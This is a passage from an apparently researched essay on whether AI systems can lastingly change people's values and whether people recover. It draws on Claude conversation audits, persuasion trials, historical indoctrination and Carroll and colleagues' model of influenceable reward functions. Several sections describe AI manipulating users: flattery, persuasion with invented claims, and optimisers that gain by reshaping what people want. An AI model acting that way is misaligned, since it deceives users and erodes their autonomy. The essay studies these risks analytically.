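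The campaign shows that people will organise to keep a system they are attached to, and that they may see its removal as the harm. It doesn't show that manipulation caused the attachment, or that the model had made these users worse off. Their objections delayed the withdrawal, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off without users' agreement. A model that people can download and run themselves would be harder to withdraw.

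### Regret in ordinary conversations

All the experiments so far gave people a system the researchers had chosen. *Who's in Charge?* instead examines 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, in which people used Claude for their own purposes. A newer version of Claude rated each relevant conversation for "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that it would distort the user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead to actions at odds with their values. More than 95 per cent of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so this isn't a demanding test.

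Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives these rates:

| Type of severe potential | Rate |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 |

Risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

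Besides the potential for harm, *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. It found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, and no distorted value judgements.

The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs-up than average. But approval was below average where users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. Some had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition. These people still condemned what they had done by their earlier standards,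 so regret can survive this kind of influence.

The low ratings don't show how often regret survives, because the classifier frequently identified such cases by the user's regret. It would have missed someone who had acted against their earlier values and was delighted with the result. For the same reason, the failure to detect any distorted value judgements in the main sample is weak evidence that there were none. A user whose values had shifted would probably not mention it, especially in the conversation that shifted them.

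Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them were an exception to the pattern of regret, and they went on rating their conversations above average. Some had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and had ended relationships or sent accusing messages, and most of them showed no regret. Plain deception would produce the same pattern, because its victims are content until they find out. The conversations don't show how these users responded if a friend later tried to correct them.

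Anthropic points out that these users took an active part, asking Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong and usually accepting the answer. That is a good reason to hesitate before calling the influence manipulation. It also means the users would probably remember the result as their own choice.

### How long persuasion lasts

Persuasion trials follow people for longer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had British adults discuss political issues with language models instructed to argue for a particular position. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on their views remained.

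In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems were more persuasive than each of the human groups. Of the participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

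In September 2026 the researchers went back to 2,782 of these people, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk by about six-sevenths, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

A final experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered another chance to donate, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

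The AI's persuasive advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 on average. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and length, it managed about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants were almost unable to tell when a partner was making things up, so to recover they would have needed somebody else to correct them.

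But influence that works by supplying claims, true or false, can leave people's standards unchanged. A person who backs a policy because of an invented statistic has a reason to withdraw that support after learning the statistic is false. The follow-up didn't test this, since people gave their opinions again without first hearing any corrections.

### What the studies measured, and the sceptic's case

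None of these studies shows a lasting change of values that resists correction. They measured ratings, attitudes, attachment, intentions and donations, and most took no measurements after the influence ended.

| Study | What it measured | Longest gap between influence and measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Sense of being right, willingness to repair a conflict, trust in the AI | None |
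| Ibrahim and colleagues | Preferred source of advice, satisfaction with social contact | None after the three weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Liking, attachment, intentions, wellbeing | None for daily users; a month after a single conversation |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Signs of risk and regret in conversations, thumbs-up ratings | None beyond the conversation |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political attitudes | One month |
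| Hackenburg and colleagues | Policy attitudes, donations | Five to ten months for attitudes, about four and a half for donations |

A sceptic can reasonably find this record reassuring, since the large differences faded and only small ones lasted. Claims about irresistible influence also have a poor history. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that messages flashed on a cinema screen too briefly to notice had sold more Coca-Cola. He later admitted making up the result. Hackenburg and colleagues note that outside a paid survey, few people will give a persuasive stranger 14 minutes of sustained attention. Limited attention and existing opinions both make people harder to persuade, and AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle.

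The sceptic seems to be right about single conversations with strangers, since nothing here suggests that one chat can make people indifferent to their own losses. It is less clear whether influence that continues for months could do so, because a chatbot that someone consults every day could renew its effects before they faded. Developers may unintentionally encourage such influence if they train models on users' immediate approval.

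Trials are also poor at identifying the people influenced most, because an average effect of half a point could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a great deal. No ethics committee would let researchers spend a year turning volunteers against their families, taking over their finances and teaching them to be glad of it, so the lack of such a trial is little evidence of what would happen if someone tried. People have tried it without AI, in sects and prison camps, and researchers have followed some of the victims for decades.

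## Whether people return to their earlier values unaided

A society could leave victims of manipulation to recover on their own if the changes to their values wore off with time, or if they sought correction whenever they were free to. Researchers have studied both possibilities in people influenced by governments and religious movements, whose influence often lasted far longer than any AI trial has.

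### Free access to blocked news

The closest test of whether people seek correction comes from China. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, offered 963 students at two Beijing universities 18 months' free use of software that bypasses the state's internet censorship. The software normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. Another 513 students received no software. Chen and Yang chose at random who got the offer, and excluded 331 students who were already paying for such tools.

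Only 55 per cent of the students who received the software alone activated it. They probably hadn't overlooked the message, because 86 per cent of the students who won a video-streaming subscription in the same way activated it within a week. About a quarter of those who activated the software made little use of it. The rest spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5 per cent of these active users regularly read foreign news sites, and the habit did not spread over time. Chen and Yang could not see what students read on social media, but the students spent no more time on foreign sites when censored news broke.

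Fewer than 1 per cent of the students were unaware of the censorship, so ignorance of it does not explain why most didn't look for the news the state was withholding. About 69 per cent did not say they completely trusted the central government, so most also had some doubts about the state.

Two-thirds of the students with the software also received four months of encouragement. For the first two months, newsletters introduced them to blocked news sites and explained that these often covered events differently. The newsletters made almost no difference to what they read. In the next two months, Chen and Yang set four quizzes and paid $2.50 for each correct answer. Students could find the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Those who had activated the software were soon spending 5.6 minutes a week on the site. Such a small payment probably would not have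 overcome a serious fear of the government.

The students kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the following year, the encouragement added an average of 3.4 minutes a week to their reading time, counting students who never activated the software as zero. That is a small increase, but paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes a week. In the week the Panama Papers story broke, the students' reading time was more than double its usual level.

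By the end, the encouraged students also rated their trust in the central government about 1.6 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than students who had not been reading foreign news. They were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on applying to graduate schools abroad, from a baseline of 21 per cent, but no more likely to report joining protests. The effects were larger among students who had started with more favourable views of the government. One would expect the opposite if loyalty had made them dismiss bad news, though Chen and Yang advise caution about comparing subgroups.

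When the free subscription ended, 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to renew it. Including those who planned to buy a different tool, 52 per cent were likely to keep their access. Students who never read foreign news also wanted to keep the software, so some of this demand was for Google and entertainment.

Chen and Yang think students were initially uninterested mainly because they underestimated the value of foreign news. Someone who expects to learn nothing from a newspaper doesn't open it, so she never finds out that she was wrong. The quizzes rewarded students for their first few visits, and after that many thought the paper was worth reading. The experiment can't rule out other explanations, such as habit or procrastination over installing the software.

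Even with full access, these students hardly looked for correction, which supports the worry that manipulated people may lack the motive to recover. But four small payments were enough to bring out that motive. The effect could also spread, since a student who knew about a censored event made a roommate about 12 percentage points more likely to know about it. In a simulation based on these results, giving every student the software raised the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers by only 3 percentage points. Adding the encouragement raised it by another 30 points, to 98 per cent.

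Researchers prompted the students, however, so this was not an unaided return. It was also not clearly a return, because the students had grown up with censorship. They were also an elite group, and about a quarter of them dropped out before the final survey.

### Fifty years after Nazi schooling

Views that people learn as children can outlast the regime that taught them. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 in which Germans answered seven questions about Jews on a scale from 1 to 7, with 7 the most hostile. They analysed about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents. They counted a respondent as a committed antisemite if he or she scored at least 6 on each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly responsible for their own persecution,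 and exploit their status as victims for financial gain.

About 4 per cent of all respondents met this definition. Among those born in the 1930s, the share was about 10 per cent, more than double that of people born in the decade before or after. They were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, and between their late fifties and mid-seventies when they answered the surveys. As children, they had encountered racial ideology throughout the school curriculum, and it took up 45 of the 105 pages in the Hitler Youth's official handbook for instruction.

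People born in the 1920s were older when they were exposed to the same propaganda, and they too gave more hostile answers on average. But the men in this group were not unusually likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical had died in the war, since such men often volunteered for Waffen-SS units with very heavy casualties. In places with more antisemitic activity, fewer men of that age survived to answer the survey. If they are right, the surveys understate the indoctrination's effect on young men.

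The indoctrination was most effective where it agreed with what people already thought. In the third of districts that had voted most heavily for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912, nearly 8 per cent of respondents of all ages were committed antisemites, compared with just over 2 per cent in the third that had supported those parties least. The additional hostility of the 1930s generation was also greater where those parties had done well. The local number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi Party members had no detectable effect on it. Voigtländer and Voth therefore attribute it to schools and youth organisations, but these reached the whole country, so there are no towns without them for comparison.

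About 90 per cent of the 1930s generation did not meet the definition of committed antisemites, despite one of the most ambitious indoctrination programmes ever attempted. The surveys don't show how many of them had once held such views, because nobody asked them the same questions in 1945. If 40 per cent were committed antisemites then, three-quarters of those later gave up the position, but if only 12 per cent were, just one in six did. Comparing generations also can't fully separate the effects of schooling from those of bombing, flight or the loss of a father.

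Still, the gap between generations lasted for half a century after the regime fell, even though other views were widely available, at least in the West. A child born in 1935 had no earlier opinion of Jews to return to, so it would be odd to call this a failure to return.

### East Germans and the role of the state

Reunification in 1990 put East Germans, who had lived under communism for up to 45 years, in the same political system as West Germans. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used this to test whether the old system had changed what people wanted from the state. In 1997 and 2002, respondents to a large household survey said who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care. The researchers compared those who answered "only the state" or "mostly the state" with everyone else.

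In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to favour the state, depending on the question. By 2002 the gap had shrunk by between 2.3 and 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln projected this forward in a straight line. A gap of 16 points that shrinks by 2.3 points every five years, for example, closes in about 35 years:

(16 / 2.3) × 5 ≈ 35.

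They estimated that full convergence would take roughly 20 to 40 years, or one to two generations, including the seven years between reunification and the first survey.

Among people who answered in both years, the change was about two-thirds as large as in the whole sample. The remaining third therefore came from older people dying and younger people reaching adulthood, not from anyone changing their mind.

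The gap between East and West Germans did not keep closing at a steady rate. When the survey repeated its questions in 2017, the gap had narrowed significantly further on only one of them, support for unemployed people. The 2,327 people who had answered in all three years showed no significant further convergence after 2002. At the 2002–2017 pace, the gap over support for sick people would take another 98 years to close. Some of the convergence also came from West Germans favouring a larger role for the state, so it doesn't always mean that East Germans had come to favour a smaller one.

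Favouring public pensions is not a harm, and about a quarter of the gap between East and West Germans reflected the East's being poorer and gaining more from redistribution, rather than communism's effect on people's values. Still, the case shows how slowly a standard can change after the system that encouraged it has gone.

A society can return to its earlier values even if none of its members do. Suppose an attacker persuades 600 of a town's 1,000 adults. Thirty years later, 400 of the 600 have died, and people who were never persuaded have taken their places. Support for the attacker's view has fallen from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. The town has recovered in a sense, but only by replacing its residents. This takes decades, and it depends on the next generation not learning the view at home. In Germany, some children did learn their parents' views.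 Among young adults born after reunification, those with a parent from East Germany were more likely to favour state support on two of five questions.

The fall of a regime is also weak evidence about its people's values. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule, so we can infer little from its end about whether Germans would have ended it themselves. In 1989 East Germans helped bring down their own government, but many continued to favour a large role for the state. Decades of influence had affected their values on this point without removing their wish to be rid of the regime. This is strong evidence against assuming that people whose values have been altered always lose the wish to recover.

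### Adults who join a movement and leave it

Adults who convert after brief, intense persuasion often change back. The Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea, invited potential recruits to residential workshops, where critics said it brainwashed them. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied people who attended these workshops in Britain and reported in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) that the great majority never joined. Most who did join left voluntarily within a few years, without the forcible "deprogramming" that some families arranged.

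The fact that most people left is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few days of pressure can remove an ordinary adult's wish to leave. It is weaker evidence about the minority who stayed, who are the people a planner would worry about. Other exceptions include the prisoners of war who refused repatriation when they were free to go home. People can also leave a movement without returning to their earlier values, for example if they still believe its theology and object only to fourteen-hour days of fundraising.

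### Age, continued influence, outsiders and prompting

The cases differ in the age at which people were first influenced, whether the influence continued, whether they could hear from outsiders, and whether anyone prompted them to reconsider.

| Case | Age at exposure | Did the influence continue? | Access to outsiders | Prompt to reconsider | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing students, software only | From childhood | Yes | Free but little used for news | None | Almost none read foreign news |
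| Beijing students, software and encouragement | From childhood | Yes | Free and used | Newsletters and paid quizzes | Reading and changes of opinion lasted at least a year |
| Germans born in the 1930s | Childhood | Ended in 1945 | Wide in the West, restricted in the East | Official re-education after the war | About 10 per cent committed antisemites some 50 to 60 years later |
| East Germans | Childhood to old age | Ended by 1990 | Wide after 1989 | Life under new institutions | Gap narrowed, then nearly stopped narrowing |
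| Unification Church recruits | Mostly young adults | While they stayed | Available, though less so inside | None needed for most | Most left within a few years |

Only Chen and Yang assigned any of these conditions at random. The other cases differ in several ways besides what people came to believe, so comparing them can suggest explanations but not establish them.

It probably matters whether the manipulation began in childhood. An adult who joins a movement at twenty-three can compare it with her earlier life. She formed standards before she met the recruiters, and she has friends who remember what she used to care about. A child learns his standards while learning to trust the adults who teach them, and he may later use those standards to judge any evidence against those adults. His parents and neighbours may share his teachers' views. Alfons Heck, who rose high in the Hitler Youth,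 wrote that children born into Nazism had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to resist it.

The East German figures complicate this explanation. People born after 1975 had known communism only as children and young teenagers, and they differed from West Germans of the same age by 3 to 11 points. Among people born in 1930 or earlier, the gap was 21 to 49 points. The length of exposure and what people experience afterwards may therefore matter as much as the age at which exposure starts. The youngest East Germans spent their early adulthood in the new system, while the oldest had already spent most of their working lives in the old one. Experience may also correct some views more readily than others. People deal with pensions and unemployment pay in everyday life, but a German who believed in a Jewish conspiracy in 1960 could easily go years without knowingly meeting a Jew.

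Continued influence can make a temporary effect look lasting. Suppose each conversation with an influencer moves someone's opinion by 10 points, and the effect halves every month. After a single conversation, 5 points remain after one month and 2.5 after two. If the conversation is repeated every month, the effect builds up to about 20 points just after each one, because each new conversation replaces the half that has faded. To a friend, this would look like a settled conviction, but less than 1 point would remain five months after the last conversation.

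If the effects of influence fade on their own, stopping the influencer would be most of the remedy. The persuasion trials fit this pattern reasonably well, since most of the effect of one conversation with an AI was gone within months. The German surveys do not, because part of the effect remained decades after the teaching ended. Lasting and temporary influence might look the same while the influencer is active, so a government that had never interrupted a campaign would not know which kind it faced.

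Access to outsiders seems to help only people who use it. The Beijing students could read almost anything but chose not to read the news. Chen and Yang also mention a study which found that access to West German television made East Germans more supportive of their own regime. Open borders and uncensored networks are worth having for other reasons, but a resilience plan that relied on them alone would depend on people wanting to use them, and manipulation may have removed that desire.

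Prompting looks more promising, though the evidence comes from a single experiment. It worked on students who had no strong loyalty to protect and lost nothing by reading a newspaper. A member of a movement who has given up her flat and friends has much more at stake.

None of these influencers could adapt to each member of a large population. Members of the Unification Church could tailor their approach to only a few dinner guests at a time. The Hitler Youth had one handbook for everybody, and China's censors block the same sites for every student. Nazi teaching worked best on people whose prejudices it happened to match, which suggests that an influencer able to find out what each person already resents could do better with the same effort. An AI system in daily contact with someone might also detect her first doubts, perhaps from an unusual question about the movement she belongs to, and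 respond to them before she tells anyone else.

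## Which of a person's values should judge the change

The residents who sent the repair crew home think nothing needs repair, but they have suffered a serious loss by the values they held before the campaign. Unless those values return on their own, anyone who wants to help has to decide which set of values to judge by, and more facts about electricity may not settle the question. Designers of AI systems face the same problem, because a system built to give people what they want may be able to change what they want.

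### A model in which the person keeping score can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) begins with a woman called Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. The assistant can follow either request. If its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may also learn to soothe her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly. She would then be satisfied, but her earlier self might be horrified.

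Computer scientists usually describe such problems with a Markov decision process. This is a model with a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the world, and a reward function that scores what happens. The reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change, in what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

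- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the actions the system can take
- T, the probability that an action in a given situation leads to each new state of the world and each new cognitive state
- R_θ, a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ in Θ

The system can therefore change the person as well as the world, and different versions of that person can score the same event differently. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores best under every cognitive state the person could reach.

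A cognitive state includes anything that affects how someone scores events, such as beliefs, emotions and values. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward function, though in practice the two are hard to separate. If someone has only acquired a false belief, one could correct for it by scoring events as that person would with correct beliefs, but there is no equally obvious correction for altered values.

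### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state if he has left it. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates them at +100 and −100.

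Suppose the system scores each step by the values Bob holds when that step begins. He starts in his natural state, so the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100. Over h steps, constant influence earns

−100 + 100(h − 1) = 100h − 200,

while doing nothing earns 10h. Influence therefore wins when 90h is greater than 200, which means from three steps onwards. Over two steps the totals are 0 for influence and 20 for doing nothing, but over ten steps they are 800 and 100. Bob's original values would put ten steps of influence at −1,000, but they count only once, because he holds them for only one step.

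Someone might reply that Bob should have given the first exposure a much worse score, since it leads to all the others. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores to match, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Adding the scores also treats them as amounts on a common scale. Carroll and colleagues show that this can override a preference that never changes. Suppose a man in his first state scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence moves him to a second state, in which he scores being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. In both states he prefers to be left alone. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 15, but influencing him twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system does best by influencing him, which he always objects to, because influence moves him into a state in which he gives both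 options higher scores.

### When the change cannot be undone

Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about permanent changes. It applies to cases with a finite number of states, no element of chance and two possible cognitive states. The person moves from the first cognitive state to the second only if the system takes a particular action, and can never move back. The system scores each step by the person's values at the time. If the highest possible long-run average score per step is greater for the changed person than for the unchanged person, then over a long enough period every optimal policy will change the person.

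Making the change loses a fixed number of points, while the gain from it grows with time. If the change loses 1,000 points and then adds 1 point per step, it makes up the loss after 1,000 steps, even if the person being changed would have fought to prevent it.

Bob's case does not meet the theorem's conditions, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system leaves him alone. Influence prevails in his case only because the system keeps renewing it, so he needs no repair beyond stopping the system. The person in the theorem stays changed after the system stops, which is the case that matters for lasting harms that alter values.

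### Eight rules for whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing a policy. In the table, r(θ, t) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step t. The person's actual state at step t is θₜ, so θ₀ is the initial state and θₕ the final one. Each sum runs over all h steps. Where chance is involved, the system maximises the expected total.

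| Rule | What the system maximises | What it does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | Influences him, from three steps onwards |
| Final reward | Σ r(θₕ, t) | Influences him |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | Leaves him alone if he starts in his natural state, influences him if he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ of r(θ, t) over every θ, each weighted by its probability at step t if the system does nothing | Leaves him alone |
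| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies under which his cognitive states develop as they would if the system did nothing | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | Follows whichever values he holds now |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ\*, t), where θ\* is a cognitive state that someone has picked as the correct one | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | No total; it accepts a policy if every θ scores it at least as high as doing nothing, and no other such policy is better for one θ and worse for none | Leaves him alone |

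Carroll and colleagues find a fault in every rule. Bob's example already shows the problem with real-time reward. Final reward is attractive because people often understand events better in hindsight, but it lets the system shape that later judgment. In Bob's case, influencing him increases the final reward even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate replies after reading them, and think this may help explain why chatbots flatter.

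Initial reward looks safer, because the system gains nothing by changing the values used for scoring. But those values may be bad, and the rule can lock them in. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns its goals from a patient who approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. It will encourage those habits even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Measuring his values again later may not help, because the chatbot may have kept them from changing.

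The same rule can also change people. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates each step at −10.

Natural shifts reward allows for the ways people change on their own. Under it, the system still pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone. It also does not aim to help people become better than they would have been without the system. Constrained real-time reward has the same drawback and also forbids any influence on how a person's cognitive state develops. In most of the examples, the system can then do nothing, and a tutor or therapist that had no effect on people would be useless.

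Myopic reward prevents the system from planning a long campaign, but it makes the system less capable and doesn't prevent influence that earns reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now even though it loses the user's trust later. How well privileged reward works depends on the choice of θ\*, which people disagree about.

ParetoUD permits a system to influence a person only if no version of that person would, by their own scores, be worse off than if the system did nothing. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But a single objection blocks a policy, so when a person's possible selves disagree strongly, doing nothing might be the only option left.

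Another example suggests that no rule of this kind will always work. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will want once she has energy. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the scores has to treat them alike. Telling them apart requires other information, such as how each of them came to hold their new values.

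### Applying the rules to restoration

Restoration means deliberately bringing a person or group back towards their earlier values. Carroll and colleagues do not discuss it, so what follows extends their model, using invented numbers.

Suppose an attack has made Bob a conspiracy theorist, and this time he will stay one unless somebody restores him. By his earlier values, a year of his old life scores 15 and a year as a conspiracy theorist scores −10. By his altered values, a year as a conspiracy theorist scores 10 and a year of his old life scores −10. Restoration returns him to his old life at once. He spends the first year resenting it and then gets his old values back. These are the totals over ten years:

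| Values used to score the ten years | Restore him | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Those recorded before the attack | 150 | −100 |
| Those recorded after the attack | −100 | 100 |
| Those he holds in each year | 125 | 100 |
| Those he holds at the end | 150 | 100 |

Judging the change by a person's initial values favours restoration only if someone recorded those values before the attack. If a helper first meets Bob afterwards and asks what he wants, the helper will record the altered values, and a system that faithfully serves those values will entrench them.

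If "final values" means the values the attack left Bob with, they count against restoration, as in the second row. In the model, however, the term means the values he holds when the period ends, which successful restoration also changes. The attacker and the restorer can therefore each produce a Bob who approves of what they did, and the rule favours whoever can produce the more satisfied one. Scoring each year by the values he holds at the time has the same effect over a long enough period. If the attacker had made him twice as happy with his new life, leaving him alone would total 200 in each of the last two rows, and both rules would count against restoration.

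The unanimity test blocks restoration, because the altered Bob scores it at −100 and being left alone at 100. The test would also have blocked the attack, because the earlier Bob objected to it. But an attacker can ignore the test, and a rule that protects people from being changed against their will then stops a restorer who respects it from undoing the damage.

This happens because the attack moved the baseline. Before the attack, doing nothing would have left Bob as he was, but afterwards it leaves him altered. Natural shifts reward has the same difficulty. It favours restoring Bob if the baseline is a world without the attack, but favours leaving him alone if the baseline is what happens when the restorer does nothing. Bob's scores do not determine which baseline to use, so somebody has to choose.

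### Past desires and lost ideals

Philosophers argued about these questions long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked whether someone who wanted for years to be a poet, but no longer does, still has a reason to write poems. Carroll and colleagues adapted the story of Derek from this book.

Many past desires seem to stop mattering once the person no longer has them. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a boy who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If he dislikes roller coasters by then, it would be odd to say he owes the ride to his younger self. Parfit pointed out that people want some things only on condition that they keep wanting them. Someone who looks forward to an evening swim does not want to be made to swim if they no longer want to by then.

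Ideals are different, because people often want to keep living by them even if they later stop caring about them. Parfit's example is a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and means to give them to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. She might reasonably think that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older man can't release her from it.

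How much authority the young man has may depend on what makes someone the same person over time. Parfit (1973) argued in *Later selves and moral principles* that different views of personal identity support different moral claims. He came to defend the view that psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, are what matters in a person's survival. These connections can be stronger or weaker, so after a drastic change the later person may be only weakly connected to the earlier one.

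This supports both sides. An attack that replaces most of a person's ideals resembles getting rid of that person, which makes it worse than an ordinary injury. But if the later person is something like a different person, the earlier one has less right to run the later one's life, just as the young nobleman would have no right to give away a stranger's land.

The nobleman also made his wishes clear to his wife in advance. Few people have told anyone which of their values they would want restored after an attack, though they could be asked beforehand.

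### A weighted vote among selves

One could also count the values a person holds at every stage of life. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes the most prudent life as one in which a person always acts to coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires as well as possible. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a collective of selves with different values. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, uses this idea to judge when a government may steer its citizens' choices.

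His starting point is a test by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the word "nudge" for steering a choice without removing any options. Their test is whether people would, on reflection and with full information, judge themselves better off after the nudge. L. A. Paul and Sunstein object that a nudge can change the values people use to judge it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that people can't know beforehand what an experience such as having a first child will be like for them, and that it may also change what they care about. So they can't choose simply by imagining each outcome and picking the one they would prefer.

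Suppose a man prefers to stay childless, and a government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes Thaler and Sunstein's test, but the government has pushed him towards something he did not want, knowing he would change his mind.

Elizabeth Harman gives a case that shows why being glad afterwards is a poor guide. In Pettigrew's version, a woman has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about forty. The danger will pass if she waits three months. If she conceives now, she will love her child and prefer that child to any other she might have had. She will then be glad she didn't wait, but her later gladness gives her no reason to conceive now.

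A government that required approval both before and after the nudge would still go wrong in a type of case supplied by Krister Bykvist, who has written about choices that change a person's preferences. In Pettigrew's version, a man values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will value parenthood at only 12 and the childless life at 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, yet he would end up in a life he values at 12 when he could have had one he values at 120.

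Pettigrew's solution is to give each self a weight and add up the weighted values. If the man gives his present self three times the weight of his future self, parenthood gets

(3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99,

which is less than 120, so the nudge is wrong. In the happier case, the man values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but he will value parenthood at 128 if he adopts. The same weights give parenthood 6 + 32 = 38, which is more than 12. If the weighted values also favour parenthood afterwards, Pettigrew's test permits the nudge even though the man currently prefers not to adopt.

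That result is worrying for manipulation, because enough enthusiasm afterwards could outweigh someone's present objection. The test has a safeguard, since people set the weights themselves and may give little weight to a future self whose values seem alien. Pettigrew also thinks they may give none to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent.

After an attack, however, it is the altered person who sets the weights. Take altered Bob and the yearly scores above, and suppose he gives half the weight to his present self and a quarter each to his past and future selves. Leaving him alone gets

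(1/2 × 10) + (1/4 × −10) + (1/4 × 10) = 5,

and restoration gets

(1/2 × −10) + (1/4 × 15) + (1/4 × 15) = 2.5,

so he should be left alone. If he gives his present self 0.4 and each of the others 0.3, restoration wins by 5 to 4. A small change in the weights reverses the answer, and nothing in the method says which weights are right. If the campaign has taught Bob to find his former views abhorrent, he may drop his past self from the sum altogether, and leaving him alone wins easily. An attacker who makes victims despise who they used to be therefore removes the self most likely to vote for restoration.

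### A contented patient with dementia

Doctors and families already face a conflict between earlier and later values when someone has dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin supposes that Margo, while she was well, had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed the disease, and he asks what her doctors should do.

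Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in having pleasant experiences, and Margo still has many of those. Critical interests are in what makes one's life as a whole a success, such as raising a family well or staying true to a faith. He thinks Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her doctors should follow the view she formed while she still could and respect her refusal.

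Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that following the document Margo signed would sacrifice a living woman to the preferences of someone who did not know what her life would be like. A healthy person may never have considered that she might be happy in that condition. Dresser also questioned whether the woman who signed and the woman who would die are the same person in the sense that matters. She argued that Margo's present experience should carry more weight than an old document.

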